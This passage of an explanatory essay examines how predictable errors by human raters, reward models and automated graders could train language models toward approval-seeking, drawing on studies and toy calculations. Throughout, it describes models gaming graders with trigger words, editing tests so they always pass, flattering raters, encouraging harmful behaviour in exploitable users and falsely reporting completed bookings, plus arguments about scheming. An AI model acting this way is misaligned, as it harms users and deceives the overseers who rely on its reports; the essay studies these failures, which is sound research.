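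In both cases the model could give the right answer and still avoid rejection. It can't do both when raters mark down true answers they dislike, so the effects of that bias may not be as mild as in these results.

Systematic false positives were worse. In one version, the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6 percent with a clean grader, stalled at 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6 percent when it was "python". Egashira and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then did most of the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it learned to write code-like text followed by a made-up output. Each word brought its own style of answering, and the "python" style was much worse for arithmetic.

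The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. A model could collapse even if the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start. One lopsided pattern of errors caused a collapse, while its symmetrical counterpart only stalled learning despite a strictly higher error rate. When a trigger word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, which fits the earlier calculation that a model benefits from following a bias only if the bias is reliable.

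These experiments used small models on one arithmetic task, and researchers planted the errors. Gupta and Joshi also describe cases where the errors arose without being planted. In one, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers with generic openings, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". But policies do not always exploit a systematic error. In another study, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs and inflated the training reward, yet the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 training steps and accuracy on other tests did not fall. A policy can exploit an error only if it first happens to produce the behaviour that triggers it, as discussed earlier under exploration.

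The experiments support only the claim that training turns predictable errors into behaviour in a way that it cannot with unpredictable ones. They don't show a model seeking approval, because a model can learn to start responses with "Certainly" without any idea of what a grader is.

### How a reward model can make a slip permanent

A person who presses the wrong button will probably press the right one next time, but an automated check usually gives the same verdict on the same answer every time. *Where the Verifier Fails*, a 2026 audit of graders for mathematics, relies on this kind of regularity. It rewrites a correct answer in an equivalent form, so any rejection must be a mistake and nobody has to judge the answer again.

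Like a program, a reward model repeats the same errors, even though it learned from people. Suppose a developer collects comparisons once, and a rater mistakenly prefers a false answer to a question about an obscure landmark. If the reward model fits that comparison, it will score the false answer higher each time the question comes up. The rater's mistake was random, but for the policy it is systematic, because the error now depends only on the question and the answer.

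The policy can then search for such errors. Imagine 1,000 equally good answers whose scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The luckiest answer will score about 3.2 points too high. If enough new raters score it, their errors average out and the lead disappears. A frozen reward model would repeat the same error each time, so the answer stays 3.2 points ahead and training pushes the policy towards it. Among a million answers, the luckiest scores nearly 4.9 points too high.

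However, a reward model has to fit many comparisons with the same weights, so it does not simply memorise each mistake. On common types of question, careful ratings outweigh the occasional mistake. Mistakes are most likely to affect the model where there are few comparisons to correct them, as with the obscure landmark.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of this outvoting. The researchers examined an open-source reward model whose training data included 160,800 human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. On 26 percent of those pairs, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, although it had trained on them. The researchers also had a separate language model judge which answers were better. Where it had a preference, it agreed with the human on 86 percent of the pairs that the reward model had ranked as the human did all along, but on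 only 34 percent of those that the reward model still ranked the opposite way after training. So the reward model may have overridden many labels that were arbitrary or mistaken. But the two models could also share a preference that the human raters lacked, and the answers in many pairs were hard to tell apart.

The same study looked for recurring biases. Other things being equal, the reward model scored eloquent text about 0.8 points higher, compared with 2.1 points higher for harmless text. The researchers then had another model change the tone of a random 1 percent of the pairs without changing the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the features tested, only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to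 favoring the other answer rose by 13 percent.

This effect is small, but a policy can use a cheerful tone on any topic, so it has many chances to learn to do so. The source of the bias is less clear. An earlier version of the reward model, trained without Anthropic's comparisons, gave eloquence an even larger bonus of 1.4 points, so Anthropic's raters cannot be the only source.

Random mistakes that the reward model has learned also reinforce different motivations than biases that raters share. No actual rater believes the false answer about the obscure landmark, so rewarding it doesn't reinforce approval-seeking. It instead reinforces a policy that found the error by trial and error, or a reward-seeking model. A preference for cheerfulness that raters have and the reward model has copied reinforces both approval-seeking and reward-seeking.

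The harm frozen errors can do also depends on the size of the largest ones. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from its starting model, with the distance measured by KL divergence. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates that answer by a billion points. A policy that gives it once in a thousand times gains a million points on average. Its KL divergence is only about 0.006, so the penalty is tiny, and the other 999 answers are no better than before.

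Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, and unrelated to the answer's quality, loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting model produces better answers. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot cause the heavy-tailed problem, because no error can exceed one point.

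### What disagreement between raters can reveal

Raters often disagree. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its raters agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters.

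These figures sound alarming, but random error could explain them without implying that training fails. If two raters each make independent mistakes with probability e on a choice between two answers, they agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 73 percent corresponds to an error rate of about 16 percent, which would leave a gap of 0.68 between right and wrong answers.

Agreement figures don't measure the errors that matter most for approval-seeking, which are the ones raters share. If every rater believes the Great Wall myth, they will agree perfectly and all be wrong. To measure a shared mistake, a developer needs an independent way to establish the truth, and developers often use raters because they don't have one.

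Selecting raters for agreement may make shared mistakes more common. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. This kind of screening removes careless raters, whose random mistakes a model cannot exploit, but it would also tend to keep raters who share the researchers' blind spots. Anthropic did not filter its raters by agreement, and hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well.

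Coyne also questions whether disagreement is always error. Two people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive without either being mistaken. Treating disagreement as noise can make sense when raters stand in for a company's designers or report on a matter of fact. But when raters represent the public's values, their differences are part of what the developer wants to know.

A model that cannot tell who will rate its answer cannot predict such a disagreement, just as it cannot predict a misclick. If something in the conversation reveals the rater's politics, the model can predict the rating and tailor the joke to the rater. So an error that is random for a weak model can be systematic for a stronger one, even if the raters stay the same.

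### Would a more varied pool of raters cancel the errors?

In her *Appendices*, Cotra considers whether honesty might be the only strategy that works with every rater in a large and varied group, if the raters are wrong in different directions. To train Alex, the model in her scenario, developers could recruit people with different values, knowledge and misconceptions, or have a Republican score answers that Alex wrote for a Democrat. She grants that this might help somewhat, since a model that doesn't know whether it is dealing with a conservative or a liberal may often behave less manipulatively.

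She does not think it would make honesty the best strategy. Alex could look for clues about who was likely to be rating it, and some tactics work on nearly everyone, such as flattery, which she calls "fairly universal". She also thinks variety could make matters worse. A simple habit of being helpful and honest might earn the most reward in a narrow range of situations, but simple habits fail more often in a very wide range with many tricky cases. A model then does better by working out each time what will score well.

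*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) models each rater's score as the true value of an action, plus that rater's bias, plus noise. Averaging over many raters shrinks the noise towards zero but leaves the average bias. If half of the raters add a point to left-leaning answers and the other half subtract one, their biases cancel. If everyone adds a point for flattery, the average bias is one point, however many raters there are.

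Majority voting can reduce random errors but make a shared mistake more likely to prevail. Five independent raters who are each right 80 percent of the time produce a correct majority 94 percent of the time. But if 60 percent of people believe a myth, a panel of five will endorse it by majority vote 68 percent of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so about 98 percent of the time. Replacing people with AI judges does not obviously help. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that the models together counted as about two independent votes.

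Ghasemi and Crowley simulated how agents learn when most evaluators are biased. In one test, an agent moved around a grid containing a valuable goal, dangerous lava and a "candy" square with a slightly negative value. Eighty percent of the evaluators reported that the candy was worth 10 points. Agents that learned from the average or median report headed for the candy. In a separate test, the researchers tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each evaluator's reliability from the pattern of agreement among evaluators. It worked very well with 20 percent of evaluators biased, began to deteriorate at 40 percent and failed at 60 percent.

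They also prove that an agent that successfully maximises such feedback loses true value at a steady rate. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the feedback ranks the wrong action highest, so the simulations are more informative than the proof about when consensus breaks down.

They propose occasionally checking evaluators against a rule or fact that the developer already knows, and giving less weight to those who fail. In the simulations this recovered good behaviour even with 80 percent of evaluators biased. But the researchers programmed the biases and wrote the checks by hand. The evaluators who praised the candy also played down the danger of the lava, so a check on the lava exposed them. A real rater who enjoys flattery might still judge danger accurately and pass that kind of check.

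## How many errors would it take?

If raters misjudge one question in a hundred in a way that a model can predict, an approval-seeking model's advantage over an honest one, averaged over all questions, is a hundredth of the extra reward it gets on each misjudged question. Whether this small advantage matters depends on how it adds up over training and on how much reward the model loses elsewhere by trying to predict its raters. The following calculation uses invented round numbers to show how these factors combine.

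### Two strategies in competition

Suppose a chatbot has two complete strategies and follows one of them in each *episode*, meaning one question, one answer and one reward. The honest strategy tells the truth. The approval-seeking strategy predicts what the rater believes and says that. At the start, the chatbot follows the approval-seeking strategy once for every 1,000 times it follows the honest one, so the odds are 1 to 1,000. Each episode then changes the logarithm of those odds by

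Δ(log-odds) = α × (e × d − c)

Here α is the step size, e is the share of episodes in which the rater makes a mistake that the chatbot can predict, and d is the reward the chatbot gains from each such mistake. The term c is the reward that the chatbot loses by predicting raters, averaged over all episodes. These losses come from wrong guesses about what a rater believes and from raters who notice the flattery and mark it down. Random errors don't count toward e because neither strategy can anticipate them.

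Let e be 1 percent, d be 1, c be 0.002 and α be 0.01. In 1,000 episodes, the approval-seeking strategy gains ten points from raters' mistakes and loses two. The log-odds rise by 0.00008 per episode and must rise by a total of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, before the chatbot is equally likely to follow either strategy. That takes about 86,000 episodes. Little seems to happen for most of that time. After 43,000 episodes, the chatbot follows the approval-seeking strategy only 3 percent of the time.

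| Predictable errors (e) | Cost (c) | Episodes until even odds | Predictable errors met by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 86,000 | 860 |
| 0.5% | 0.002 | 230,000 | 1,150 |
| 0.21% | 0.002 | 6.9 million | 14,500 |
| 1% | 0.012 | Never | – |

No fixed number of errors is enough to make approval-seeking win, because the strategy keeps incurring a penalty between errors. With a penalty of 0.002, the break-even error rate is 0.2 percent. Honesty wins below that rate, and approval-seeking takes millions of episodes to win just above it. With a penalty of 0.012, approval-seeking loses twelve points for every ten it gains, and its odds fall to about 1 in 5,600 after 86,000 episodes. Longer training strengthens whichever trend is already under way but never reverses it.

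If honesty can at best tie with approval-seeking, as Cotra claims, then approval-seeking carries no penalty, and any predictable rater error is eventually enough to favour it. A real model would sometimes guess wrongly what a rater believes, but probably less often as it learned which raters believe what. The break-even rate of rater errors could therefore fall during training even if the raters stayed the same. The penalty also depends on the kind of exploit. In a footnote to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra expects people to punish a blatant grab for reward much more heavily than softer ways of playing to their biases.

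### Why the number of episodes is so uncertain

The calculation assumes that a given lead moves the log-odds equally fast whether approval-seeking is rare or common. Rad and colleagues derive an update of this form for training that limits how far the policy can move at each step. Under the simpler rule described earlier, the average push is also multiplied by p × (1 − p), where p here is the probability that the chatbot follows the approval-seeking strategy. At odds of 1 to 1,000, that factor is about 0.001. Starting from those odds, the same lead of 0.008 takes about 12.7 million episodes to produce even odds, instead of 86,000.

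The starting odds also matter far more under the plainer rule. If they were one in a million, the wait would grow about a thousandfold under that rule but only double with the constant push. Luck can matter too. Rad and colleagues point out that training samples only a few answers to each question, so a strategy's share drifts at random, much as the frequency of a gene does in a small population.

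So the figure of 86,000 is not an estimate for any real system. *SimHack* (2026), which presents a method for predicting when reward hacking will begin in a training run, reports that the onset shifts with model size, learning rate, the number of answers sampled per question and even the order of the questions.

### What if training penalises change?

In the two-strategy calculation, the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, with strength b, pulls the log-odds L back towards their starting value L₀:

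ΔL = α × [(e × d − c) − b × (L − L₀)]

The further the odds move, the harder the penalty pulls, until it cancels the advantage of approval-seeking. The log-odds then settle at

L = L₀ + (e × d − c) / b

With the lead of 0.008 and b at 0.01, the log-odds of approval-seeking rise by only 0.8, from odds of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 450. The chatbot makes 95 percent of that change in the first 30,000 episodes, and millions more would make almost no difference. With b at 0.001, the log-odds rise by 8, and approval-seeking ends up ahead by about 3 to 1. The penalty makes the final odds depend on the starting odds, which would otherwise affect only how long the winning strategy takes to dominate.

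Training runs do sometimes level off like this. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit a flaw in the grading of coding tasks. When the researchers doubled training on an easy set of tasks from 400 to 800 steps, the rate of reward hacking barely changed. They attribute the low rate to the easier tasks. A model that can solve a problem properly has less to gain from cheating, so the rate can level off without a penalty.

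The calculation also overstates the effect of penalties, because it assumes they act on motives. A real penalty compares the probabilities of answers, so a change of motive incurs no penalty where an approval-seeking model and an honest one would give the same answer, which is most of the time. The two differ on the Great Wall question, but there the chatbot gains a full point for agreeing, not the hundredth of a point it gains on average over all questions. With b at 0.01, the log-odds of agreeing settle 100 above their starting value, which makes agreement practically certain.

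If the chatbot began by agreeing 10 percent of the time, b would have to be above about 0.45 to keep agreement below half. A penalty that strong would also make it hard for training to correct the chatbot's honest mistakes.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a more selective restraint. It shows that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. It then derives a policy that is no more sycophantic than the starting model but otherwise stays as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. This largely preserves other improvements, but a developer would need a way to recognise sycophantic answers. The restraint also still applies to behaviour, regardless of the motive.

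### Rare accidents or a small gain every time?

The two-strategy calculation needs a value for e. Cotra and a reader who posts as "Not Relevant" disagreed greatly about that value in the comments under her essay.

Not Relevant argued that a model would learn many habits that earn reward before it understood much about its own training. Working out what pleases people is not that complicated, and the habits would keep working once the model understood its training, so there would be little pressure to replace them with the pursuit of reward itself. A developer could create that pressure on purpose by telling the model that today is "opposite day" and reversing the sign of every reward. But in practice, Not Relevant expected reward to differ from what people wanted only because of operator errors, cosmic rays and other very rare events.

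If accidents like these happened once in a million episodes, the two-strategy calculation would need about 690 million episodes to reach even odds, even if approval-seeking had no disadvantage. Only accidents that a model could predict would count, such as an announced opposite day, and most of them are as unpredictable as a cosmic ray.

Cotra replied that the pressure is continuous. A model can nearly always improve its score slightly by telling evaluators what they want to hear, appealing to their political or emotional biases, or hiding small flaws in its work. She thought it could do a little better in "basically every complex training episode" by thinking explicitly about reward and being slightly less than forthright.

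In the calculation, this means e is close to 1 and d is small. A gain of 0.01 in every episode adds up as fast as a gain of 1 in every hundredth episode. The small, frequent gain is also more fragile, because if raters caught the model once in a hundred episodes and took off a point each time, the advantage would disappear.

The commenter Not Relevant found the reply "pretty convincing", but wondered whether a model would learn each opportunity as a separate habit or work them all out by reasoning about reward. This bears on whether the model learns a general strategy or only a set of exceptions. Earlier in the thread, Not Relevant had asked for a fuller list of flaws in human feedback, to get some idea of how common they are.

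Her account seems closer to the truth for long or complicated answers. Raters can check only part of such an answer, and presentation affects how they judge the rest. For a short factual question, approval-seeking probably gains nothing most of the time, because there is nothing to cover up.

If a reward model did the scoring, e would stay above zero even if the raters made no errors, because the reward model would make some of its own. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, using a known score to stand for true quality. They then generated many answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers could lower true quality even when none of the training comparisons were wrong. The problem was worse when the researchers added wrong comparisons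 or used fewer comparisons overall.

### When only 2 percent of users can be exploited

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a small minority of exploitable users. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users came for help with problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Exploitable users rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged the harmful behaviour, and other users did not. Each conversation began with a user profile hinting either that the user was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Another copy of Llama played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.

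Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. The researchers saw little sign that the effect faded at smaller shares. The chatbot trained with 2 percent exploitable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change.

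However, 2 percent of the users could supply much more than 2 percent of the training signal. In each round the researchers kept only the highest-rated sixteenth (6.25 percent) of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. If every exploitable user gave a top rating, their conversations would make up almost a third of the good examples. A method that learned equally from every conversation would give these users less influence.

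The profiles also kept losses from wrong guesses low. In a follow-up where half the users were exploitable, Williams and colleagues gave both kinds of user identical openings, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It still learned to target the exploitable users, but less accurately, giving harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with them and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

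Suppose a harmful reply gains a point from an exploitable user and loses a point with anyone else. With equal numbers of each, the chatbot in the follow-up would gain about 0.28 points per conversation. If it behaved the same way when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, it would lose 0.18 points per conversation. To break even, it would have to mistake fewer than about 1.5 percent of the other users for exploitable ones, so a small minority is enough only if the model can identify it reliably. The researchers also expected the rates of harmful replies to change with the mix of users.

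The clue can be arbitrary. In another version, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red faster than it had learned to exploit users whose profile described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful.

The researchers mixed in conversations from standard safety datasets, up to 75 percent of the training data, but this did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. The two-strategy calculation gives a possible reason. If the added conversations neither reward nor punish the exploit, they shrink its gains and losses in the same proportion. At 75 percent, training then takes four times as long but pushes the model in the same direction. Williams and colleagues trained their models until the reward stopped rising, so a delay of this kind would matter less.

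Filtering worked better in some settings. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful. In a setting where the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, this stopped the chatbot from claiming it had made the booking. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

These results do not imply that 2 percent of paid raters could corrupt a model, because, as Williams and colleagues note, a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. The effect of paid raters' errors depends instead on the share of questions on which most of them make the same mistake. A chatbot that treats users with certain profiles differently may also have learned something much narrower than a strategy of seeking approval.

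### Does the share matter, or the number?

Flawed examples can also enter training before any rewards are given. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a number puzzle to solve by writing code. A model had to combine the given numbers to reach a target, but it could also edit the test that checked its answer so that the test always passed. The reward came from the test, so a model could cheat on every question. Even so, only two of the eight models trained this way learned to cheat. The others probably tried cheating too rarely to learn it.

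The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and showed them about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before training them on rewards. About 1.2 percent of these solutions were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked to cheat. Several of the models now learned to cheat within 100 steps of training on rewards, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated more than 96 percent of the time in the final test. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero. In the two-strategy calculation, the demonstrations raised the starting odds without changing e.

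Khalifa and colleagues gave three smaller models 2,000 demonstrations each, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. All three models were slower to start cheating when the share was 5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time whatever the share, as expected from the calculation without a penalty. The two Qwen models levelled off at about 19 and 40 percent when the share was 5 percent, and at 45 to 52 percent when it was higher. For them, the starting point affected how often they ended up cheating as well as how quickly they began. A penalty for departing from the starting model would have that effect, but other features of training might too.

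Lowering the reward for cheating had a large effect. After Qwen2.5-7B had seen the cheating demonstrations, the researchers deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points for each cheat they detected, while an honest solution still earned a full point. Cheating fell below 20 percent in every case, and larger deductions reduced it further. Even the smallest deduction makes cheating the worse choice on any puzzle the model can reliably solve.

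Khalifa and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Souly and colleagues on deliberate data poisoning, which found that a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of dataset size. They suggest that their much smaller models need a higher concentration. But the dataset had 2,000 demonstrations throughout, so raising the share of cheats from 5 to 20 percent also raised their number from 100 to 400. The experiment therefore rules out dataset size as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the number or the share of cheats matters.

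Repeating a few exploitable questions can also partly substitute for having many different ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model with another language model as its judge, then repeated the run on a random fifth of the questions. The smaller set should have had about the same share of questions on which the judge could be fooled, but only a fifth as many of them. Reward hacking developed faster in the smaller run. The paper suggests that a fairly small number of exploitable questions might have a disproportionate effect, though the researchers did not vary that number separately. After an initial period, the model's reward on new questions rose more slowly than in the full run, so part of what it had learned worked only on the questions it had practised.

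## Would a model learn to seek approval, or only a set of exceptions?

A chatbot could learn to repeat every myth its raters believe and still not be approval-seeking. It might tell the truth in general and make an exception for famous landmarks. Suppose the raters who believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon also like to hear that their side in politics is right and that their poems are good. A model could respond to their scores in three ways:

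1. Keep the intended values and ignore the errors, losing some reward whenever the raters are wrong.
2. Keep the intended values and add exceptions, such as "agree about politics" and "praise poems".
3. Replace the intended values with one rule, "do what the rater will approve".

Training discourages a model from ignoring rater errors, because only that option keeps losing points. A model whose exceptions cover every kind of mistake raters made in training earns as much reward as one that learned the general rule of seeking approval. The two would differ only on a new kind of mistake. Suppose a user asks about a tax deduction that doesn't exist, and the rater also believes it exists. The model with exceptions would correct the user, because it has no exception for tax. The model with the general rule would work out what the rater believes and confirm the deduction.

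### What each option costs

If reward doesn't determine whether a model learns the exceptions or the rule, something else about training must, and a common guess is simplicity. Networks do learn some patterns rather than others that fit the training data equally well. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives an example from Cotra in which a network learns to distinguish blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the network could classify the shapes by colour or by form, and it always uses colour.

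One measure of a rule's simplicity is its *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down the rule and list whatever it gets wrong. In an example with invented figures, a model starts with the intended values. Each exception, covering one kind of rater error, adds 12 bits, and replacing the intended values with a general rule about raters adds 200. Sixteen exceptions add 192 bits and seventeen add 204, so the general rule becomes the shorter description at the 17th kind of error.

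Ignoring errors has a cost too. Suppose that each score the model fails to predict adds 3 bits.

| Raters' mistakes in training | Ignore them | Add exceptions | Adopt the general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One myth, a million times | 3,000,000 bits | 12 bits | 200 bits |
| 17 kinds of mistake, 5 times each | 255 bits | 204 bits | 200 bits |
| 67 kinds of mistake, once each | 201 bits | 804 bits | 200 bits |
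| 50 random slips | 150 bits | 600 bits | 350 bits |

Whether a general rule of seeking approval is better than a set of exceptions depends on the variety of rater errors as well as their number. A single myth is never enough to favor the general rule, even if it is repeated a million times, but 85 mistakes of 17 kinds are. The general rule can be better even when no kind of mistake recurs, because it predicts new kinds of mistake. It can't predict random slips, so ignoring those is best.

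The example favors the general rule by assuming that 200 bits are enough to predict every mistake. A model can't predict what raters will approve without information about their beliefs. If it had to learn each belief from their ratings, each one would take additional bits, much as each exception does.

It is also unclear whether training minimises anything like description length. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI models will fake good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) grants that some goals are probably simpler than others, but thinks the differences may be very small compared with the size of a network.

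### Pretraining supplies both concepts

Before anyone rates its answers, a language model has already learned from human writing what honesty is. It has also learned what people say about the Great Wall, how they argue about politics and how they take criticism of their poems, so it doesn't have to learn its raters' beliefs from their ratings.

Carlsmith argues that once a network has learned a concept, making it pursue that concept should take very few extra parameters. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it is not obviously harder to pursue for someone who has learned both concepts. If a network had 2^50 concepts, each with its own address, the average address would need at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. Carlsmith offers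 this as a rough intuition about goals that lead to scheming and goals that don't, but the same reasoning applies to a choice between truth and approval.

If pretraining cut the extra length of the general rule from 200 bits to 50, the rule would become shorter than the list of exceptions at the fifth kind of error instead of the 17th. But pretraining also shortens the exceptions, since the model already has concepts of politics and poetry. If each exception took 3 bits instead of 12, the crossover would move back to the 17th kind. Pretraining that teaches a model about raters therefore favours the general rule only if it reduces that rule's extra length by a larger factor than the length of each exception.

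Pretraining may also affect which general rule a model adopts. Hubinger thinks a model is unlikely to care literally about the reward signal, because the signal is complicated to specify. It could mean the output of a mathematical function, or the state of certain transistors. He expects the simplest target to be something already in the model's picture of the world, probably about people. That would make approval-seeking more likely than reward-seeking. Carlsmith similarly finds it plausible that a model could be motivated by something close to human approval before it knows it is in training. Once it learned about raters and reward models, a small further change could redirect its motivation towards them.

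Anthropic's *Persona selection model* suggests another way a model could easily learn a general rule of seeking approval. It proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. If so, rewarding a false but agreeable answer might strengthen whichever traits make that answer likely, such as eagerness to please or ignorance. The model would not have to learn flattery one exception at a time, because its pretraining text already describes many flatterers, though it also describes many honest people. Anthropic is unsure whether later training also gives a model goals that don't belong to any character, and whether the account will still hold as that training gets longer.

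### A learner that cannot separate honesty from agreement

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, derive sycophancy from nearly the opposite assumption, that the learner has no separate concepts of honesty and agreement. Their agent can either agree with a user who is wrong or correct the user. Raters approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The agent has to estimate these, but it has only one number, θ, with which to do so:

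P(approval if it agrees) = θ

P(approval if it corrects) = 1 − θ

Any sign that agreement works therefore counts, for this agent, as a sign that honesty doesn't. If the agent has agreed in a share s of its answers, the value of θ that best fits the results is

θ = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H)

The agent agrees if θ is above 0.5 and corrects the user if it is below.

Suppose raters approve of 80 percent of corrections and 60 percent of agreeing answers, so honesty wins more approval. An agent that has always agreed sets θ at 0.6 and concludes that corrections would win approval only 40 percent of the time. It therefore keeps agreeing and never collects the evidence that would prove it wrong. An agent that has always corrected users sets θ at 0.2 and keeps correcting them. An agent with a mixed history settles on agreeing if more than 75 percent of its past answers agreed with the user, and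 on correcting if fewer did. If raters approve of fewer than half of both kinds of answer, the agent keeps switching, because trying either kind leads it to expect more approval from the other.

Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting behaviour when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. An agent that could estimate the two probabilities separately would be honest whenever p_H was higher than p_S.

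The algebra is correct, but the threshold of 0.5 comes from requiring the two probabilities to add up to 1. There is no obvious reason for that constraint to hold in a language model that already distinguishes honesty from agreement, and the update rule described earlier doesn't depend on it. If corrections average 0.8 and agreeing answers average 0.6, and the model sometimes gives each, the average update makes corrections more likely.

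The derivation also assumes approval-seeking, because the agent's only aim is a favourable verdict from the rater. It explains how an approval-seeking agent could misjudge what raters like, but not how rater errors could make an agent approval-seeking. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the pattern they predicted. That would support their thresholds but would not show what the models were aiming at.

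The proof covers many questions by applying the result to each one separately. If raters are too lenient towards agreement on some questions, agreement can persist there. Those questions would be a set of exceptions, and nothing in the proof implies that the behaviour would spread to others.

### Could the intended values survive?

In her *Appendices*, Cotra considers several reasons why training might produce an honest model even though dishonesty earns more reward. One is that honesty may be simpler, because a deceptive model has to maintain one set of beliefs and present another. Similarly, people find elaborate lies tiring and often end up deceiving themselves.

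Cotra accepts that this might be enough to favor honesty if honesty earned almost as much reward, though she is far from certain. She expects honesty to earn significantly less, because people have large blind spots. People lie despite the effort when the reward is large enough, as undercover agents do when their lives depend on it. She adds that people may find lying hard because of their evolutionary history, which a network doesn't share.

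Her reply depends on how much reward a model loses by being honest, which nobody has measured for a real training run. If raters make predictable mistakes on one question in a hundred, an honest model could fairly be said to get "almost as much" reward. Honesty's advantage in simplicity is also smaller over a set of exceptions than over the general rule of seeking approval, because a model with a few exceptions has to say something other than what it believes only on the topics they cover.

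Another reason for hope is that early lessons may last. While a model is still weak, raters catch its clumsy tricks and mark them down. The model might develop a general aversion to tricks and keep it once it is skilled enough to get away with them. Similarly, most adults who learned as children not to steal don't look for safe opportunities to do it.

Cotra finds this unpersuasive. Early training could just as well instil curiosity, a dislike of sameness or any other habit that coincided with reward. Even if a model acquired an aversion to tricks, she doubts that it would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. She also rejects the comparison with a child, because the model already knows a lot about the world before its first reward.

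In the comments under her main essay, Cotra described an experiment that could shift her view. Researchers would train a model, using any method, to pursue red things, then reward it for a while for pursuing blue things. If it kept pursuing red things, she would find it more plausible that a model could stay honest when dishonesty earned more reward. She expected sceptics to call the test unfair. It would be harsher than occasional rater errors, because with those, honest answers still earn the most reward on most questions.

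Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, might also matter because it moves in small steps and so tends to reach nearby solutions first. Carlsmith suggests that if a model has learned a slightly faulty idea of honesty, correcting that idea may be a smaller change than giving the model a different aim. But he assumes for simplicity that the raters' feedback is accurate. When a rater believes the Great Wall myth, the nearest change that earns more reward moves the model away from honesty. That change need not go as far as approval-seeking, though, because a habit of agreeing with raters about landmarks is probably nearer. This fits Turner's thesis that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

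A commenter on Cotra's essay used the same fact about small steps to argue that training might never reach skilled manipulation. A model would have to manipulate people badly before it could do so well, and if raters punish the bad attempts heavily enough, gradient descent will remove the behavior before it improves. Another reader objected that a capable model might consider deceiving its raters, judge that they would catch it, and wait, going straight from no deception to successful deception. The commenter's argument also applies less well to flattery, since even clumsy flattery often works.

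Cotra's *Appendices* address a broader version of this optimism, based on gradient descent having repeatedly worked better than theory suggested. For example, very large networks often do better on new examples than smaller ones, though one might expect a network with far more parameters than training examples to memorise the examples and fail on new ones. Cotra replies that gradient descent is surprisingly good at producing models that earn high reward and that, in new situations, keep doing what would have earned it. Where raters reward wrong answers, this can produce models that keep giving the answers raters would reward, even when those answers are wrong.

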